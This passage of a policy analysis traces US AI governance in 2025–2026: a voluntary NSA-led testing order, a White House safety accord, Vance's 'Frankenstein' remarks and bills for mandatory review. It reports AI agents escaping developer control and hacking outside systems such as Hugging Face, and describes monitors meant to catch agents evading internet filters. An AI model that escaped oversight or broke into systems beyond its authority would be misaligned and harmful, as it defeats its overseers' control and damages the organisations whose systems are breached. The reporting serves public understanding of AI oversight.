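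Bullock and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS disagreed about how much the threat to the states mattered. Bullock could find hardly any "AI-related" federal funding for states, so he thought Washington had little to withhold. Chilukuri answered, in effect, that the amount depended on how broadly officials read "AI-related", and he expected it to grow.

### Predictions and the record at the end of 2025

Few of these writers made formal forecasts, but most stated or implied expectations about what Washington would do next. The table compares those expectations with what had happened by the end of 2025.

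| Source | Expectation | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, February | Washington would not even ask developers to report large training runs | Held, though CAISI still tested models by agreement |
| Brundage, February | Security would last longer than safety as a cause | Held for the vocabulary and for CAISI's mission |
| Brundage, February | Any safety rules would be light and limited to extreme risks | Untested: there was no federal rule, though the surviving tests did focus on extreme risks |
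| Stanford HAI, after the summit | The US would regulate less and Europe might become more open to innovation | Largely held; Brussels proposed in November to delay part of the AI Act |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, July | Funding conditions might punish states with stronger AI rules | Trump ordered such conditions in December; the list of states was not yet due |
| Bullock, July | Washington had little money to use against state AI laws | Did not hold: the December order drew on existing broadband funds |

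The Trump administration's language matched Brundage's expectation about security better than its actions did. Trump's order replacing Biden's on data centres dealt with land, finance and permits, and the Action Plan only recommended high-security data centres.

The December order also undid some of the goodwill the plan had won in July. Bullock had praised the plan for respecting the states' right to pass "prudent laws", but less than five months later Trump ordered a legal campaign against state laws. Congress had still not set the single national policy that Richards and the Chamber wanted. R Street came closer to getting the permissionless innovation it hoped for, except that companies selling chatbots to the government now had to pass a test of ideological neutrality.

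It was too early to judge other predictions. Wildeford noted that the consensus on AI had changed greatly each year since 2022 and expected it to shift again in 2026. Mowshowitz thought that if Washington acted, it would probably do so hastily after a new crisis, without enough expertise. Russell saw no improvement by February 2026. At the summit in New Delhi that month, he told AFP that governments were letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth, which he called "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026).

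## The 2026 order on testing frontier models and the White House accord

Mowshowitz had thought that if Washington acted on AI, it would do so hastily after a crisis. A computer security crisis came in spring 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that the company let only a small group of partners use it. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show such models to the government before release.

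### Mythos and the order that Trump put off

When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately and wait for a patch before publishing anything. This works as long as engineers can fix flaws about as fast as people find them. According to The Next Web, the Mythos model showed that AI can find flaws faster than the existing system can disclose and patch them. Anyone with a comparable model could use the unpatched flaws to break in.

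Anthropic's partners included big technology companies and banks. On the day Trump signed the order, the company said it had added another 150 organisations, as Fortune (2026) reported. Restricting access gave these partners time to repair their systems, but it also meant that a private company decided which banks got protection first.

Officials disagreed about how far the government should step in. According to Tech Policy Press, some publicly compared the scheme they had in mind to a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI. Bessent and Cairncross pressed for more attention to security, while Sacks worried about the effect on innovation. Sacks had by then left his post as special adviser for AI but still had influence with Trump.

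Trump was due to sign a first version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. If the report about the calls is right, people in the industry used their access to weaken a testing scheme, whereas Vance had warned in Paris only about companies that ask for safety rules.

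The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days and adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the security agencies must consult. The draft already included the clause that rules out licensing, so the delay in signing mainly helped developers by shortening the wait before they could give a model to other partners.

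### What the order sets up

Most of the order is about defending computers. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gives agencies six instructions on that subject before addressing the release of new models. For example, the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, check the flaws they find, and decide which to patch first.

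The section on frontier models gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design a scheme that works as follows:

1. The agencies write classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
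3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, who use the early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days run before a model's release to the other partners, though several reports describe them as a review before public release. Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model on 1 March and a group of banks and power companies receives it on 31 March. The order sets no date for public release, which might never happen. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still take part.

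The section gives the government no power to block a model. Trump wrote that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Policy Press takes this as an explicit ban on the "FDA for AI" approach. But the clause applies only to authority under this section, and Congress could still create a licence by statute. The administration also had other means of influence, since it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that same year.

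Companies can decline to take part without penalty, as The Next Web points out. Still, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks the order may have mandatory implications because it sets up so much, including the NSA's benchmarks and a managed review period. A developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon might hesitate to refuse the NSA. The firm also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, overlooking CAISI, which had been testing models under agreements with their developers throughout Trump's second term.

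The tests in the order cover only cyberattacks. They omit biological and chemical weapons, which the Action Plan had included, and loss of control. The word "safety" does not appear in the order.

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. This helps against criminals who use AI, but the laws fit less well when an AI agent breaks into a system on its own, as happened several times that summer, because the main computer crime statute generally requires that a person acted intentionally.

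### Compared with Biden's reporting duty

Seventeen months earlier, Trump had ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department. His own scheme involves some of the same companies but differs from that requirement in almost every way.

| Point | Biden order, October 2023 | Trump order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
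| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ for biological data, until Commerce set its own thresholds | Above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report them | Not covered |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Access to the model |
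| Timing | From the planning stage | Up to 30 days before other partners get the model |
| Agencies in charge | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with Commerce consulted |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The thresholds would catch different models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations that is excellent at hacking would fall below Biden's threshold, but the NSA could designate it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations that is poor at hacking but strong in virology would have been reportable under Biden and would fall outside Trump's scheme.

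Testing a model's abilities is a better guide to danger than measuring the computing power used to train it, since training methods improve and a smaller model can overtake a larger one. But nobody can test a model until it exists. A company can work out its computing needs in advance, so Biden's officials could have learned of a large model before training began.

Trump's scheme goes further than Biden's duty in one respect, because the NSA can test the model itself. Under that duty, the government had to rely on companies' written accounts of their tests. The government already had some direct access through the testing office's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require the results to be public. The June order fixes neither problem, because developers may stay out and the benchmarks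 are classified.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Critics objected mostly to its voluntary design. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", according to California Insider. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was good news that Trump had "finally acknowledged AI poses a real threat", but that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

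Whether a voluntary scheme is enough depends on the developer. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos without any order, and a company like that will probably cooperate. A developer that is behind its rivals and short of money has the most to lose from a 30-day wait and can refuse it.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. That month an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had still not released it on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). No public version seems to have appeared by late November either. The trade publication MeriTalk relied on the wording of the June order when it described the scheme on 17 November.

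There are reasons to keep parts of the review secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just under the threshold, and a list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would interest foreign spies. But the government could publish the procedure, the names of the companies taking part and the number of models it has examined without revealing any test. Without those facts, the public cannot tell whether a developer put a new model through the review.

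The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the order and objects to accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The objection applies equally to the companies and to a government that says its framework is finished but doesn't show it.

### The companies ask for rules and Trump refuses

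In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In the worst case, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents during tests, and they worked together to hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, mentions an independent researcher's claim that OpenAI's agents had started probing the site almost two months earlier.

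On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly while governments in the United States and abroad brought in rules. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Digi24 notes that many people doubted this. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google endorsed his call, and OpenAI said it supported efforts in Congress to deal with catastrophic risks from AI.

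Trump rejected the idea in a long series of posts. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that slowing down would leave the country behind China. He claimed there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and several times called warnings that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

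In one post, Trump wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" (quoted in Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, 2026). That is partly true. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand safety reports, is still available to the president, and laws on computer crime and deceptive business practices apply to AI companies. But Trump had chosen not to use most of this power. He had cancelled the reports, and his June order made testing optional.

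### Vance's "Trojan horse"

Vance spoke to reporters on 14 September, two days after Amodei's call. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* notes that he did not name a company or explain what it might gain.

Vance had made the same argument about incumbents in Paris, but it fit the facts better in 2026. In early 2025, most large developers were resisting regulation or had lost interest in it. Now the heads of several leading companies were asking for it at the same time, when they were well ahead and new rules might hold back competitors who were catching up. They also had a legitimate reason to change their minds, because some of their systems had just broken into other people's computers.

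Later that week Vance himself weakened his argument. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* reports that at a Los Angeles event hosted by Sacks's podcast, All-In, he said he had read everything Amodei had written in recent weeks. He added that everyone he knew told him Amodei was earnest and that "It's not about regulatory capture". Some of Vance's admirers had seen Anthropic as the prime example of what he meant in Paris. From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, a blog post written the day after that speech, called Anthropic the company that had pushed hardest for "AI Safety" policies.

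Vance accepted that Amodei was sincere and responded to his warning by telling developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late to stop, he said, they should build defences against it rather than ask the government for regulation, let alone for "a one-world governance structure". He added that companies were desperate for tools to protect themselves from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models, but were being denied access.

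The demand to stop has moral appeal, because someone who believes his product may kill people should not need a law to make him withdraw it. But if Amodei's company stopped alone while its competitors carried on, it would change little and might give the lead to the least careful of them. He was asking for a rule that would slow every company down together.

Vance accepts this kind of reasoning about countries. On 14 September he said that the United States had to "stay ahead of the curve" because China was in a long-term race with it. If most American developers followed his advice and stopped, the country would lose the lead he wants to protect.

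His complaint about defensive tools is sound but harder to act on than he made it seem. A program that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in. If every company that asked were given the program, thieves would soon have it too. The trusted partners in the June order are one answer to this, and Trump had told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate.

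Digi24 treats Vance's willingness to consider that the risk might be real as a break with Trump, while Salon finds that the two men differ only in tone, not in substance. Salon is right on the immediate question, since neither man proposed any rules for the companies. But Vance also told reporters that the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly", and that Congress and the White House should agree on any regime so that it would last. He had not been this open to legislation in Paris, although he again did not say what the law should contain.

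### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after Trump's posts, he invited the companies to the White House and signed a one-page agreement with them. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Besides Trump, the signatories were Amodei, Musk (for xAI), Google's Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, in which the companies promise four layers of "controls and audits":

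- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models (whether they act as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
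- **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from all of them and sees that problems get fixed.

If an agent in training gets past the filter meant to keep it off the internet, the monitoring software should raise an alarm. The internal team should already have tested that alarm, and the auditor should have checked that the team's tests were sound. If the alarm fails anyway, someone other than the engineers responsible should tell the directors.

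This is a sensible way to run a company, and banks use something similar. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. An auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training, delay a release or tell the government when its auditor finds a serious fault.

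Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It is closer to the voluntary pledges that Biden's White House obtained in July 2023, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed. The new promises are stronger on auditing and company boards, but they don't cover bias, which Biden's list included, or publishing what models can do. The clause about unintended hacking is a direct response to the summer's incidents and concerns loss of control, a danger that the June order did not cover.

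The vocabulary also changed, with the companies and the president writing of developing AI "safely" and of meeting regularly to "improve the safety of their systems". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Huang told the gathering, "Safety is how trust is earned". Macron and von der Leyen had said much the same in Paris, where Vance told governments to worry less.

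Basu sees the accord as self-regulation made official. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text is compatible with both views, because it says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### "Super intelligence" and the new task force

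On the same day, Trump signed the order on official vocabulary that led to CAISI's third name. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Trump also asked Congress to adopt the new term in statute. In a statement reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the White House explained the change by saying that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the old name.

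Researchers already use "superintelligence" for something else, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which does not yet exist. Many of the warnings that Trump called a hoax are about that kind of AI. An official who now reads that superintelligence may escape human control could reasonably wonder whether the author means a future system or existing chatbots. Officials started with the name and had until 28 November to propose a federal definition.

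The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is more likely to affect policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent as members too. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the people named comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the testing office.

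The force has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to study the risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It is also to look at how companies report AI break-ins and other incidents, and at how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Describing his priorities to the Wall Street Journal, Clayton said, "The risk of not being first is high." Even so, in studying incident reporting, officials will again consider what developers must tell the government about dangerous behaviour in their models, a question Trump had closed on his first day in office.

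In November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which the attorney general's office had set up in a memorandum of 13 October. It will coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminal groups and companies that misuse AI. It also absorbs the task force that the department created in January to challenge state AI laws, and it will advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

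### Reversal or continuity

The trade publication PPC Land (2026) says that Trump abolished Biden's safety review and brought it back 17 months later with the June order, so that policy had come "full circle". The White House presents the order as a continuation of its existing policy. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the revocation of Biden's policies, the Action Plan and the order on ideological bias as earlier steps.

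Trump's June 2026 order invites companies to cooperate, whereas Biden required them to report to the government. A company that ignored the government would have broken the law in 2024 but would not now, so "full circle" overstates the change. The Action Plan had also recommended testing frontier models in partnership with their developers eleven months before the order. Trump opened the order by praising his own removal of "bureaucratic constraints", and nothing in the text suggests he regretted it.

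The White House's account also has a gap, because the accord includes a danger that Trump's officials left out in 2025. In June of that year, Lutnick gave the testing office a list of dangers that did not include AI systems acting on their own. Fifteen months later, Trump signed the accord, in which companies promise to monitor the alignment of their models and keep them from hacking. The accord doesn't contradict his posts, since he can believe that AI sometimes breaks into computers without believing that it will destroy humanity.

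The administration has been more willing to consider new duties when they are aimed at China. In November, officials discussed requiring American companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese AI models, according to three people cited in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters described the idea as compatible with the administration's "broader anti-regulation stance on AI". If officials adopted it, Airbnb would have to disclose that it uses a Chinese model for customer service, but American developers could still keep their safety test results private.

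### Bills for mandatory testing

Congress may make the NSA's review compulsory. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to hand over covered models before release and again after substantial changes, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

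After that, a developer could generally release the model only if it followed the NSA's recommendations or the government missed its deadline. This is much stricter than anything Biden ordered. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer also argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. If he is right, the auditors in the White House accord cannot replace the NSA.

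The elections of 3 November improved the prospects for such bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Members of both parties have formed an AI safety caucus in the House. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

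Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Trump could veto any that pass, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.
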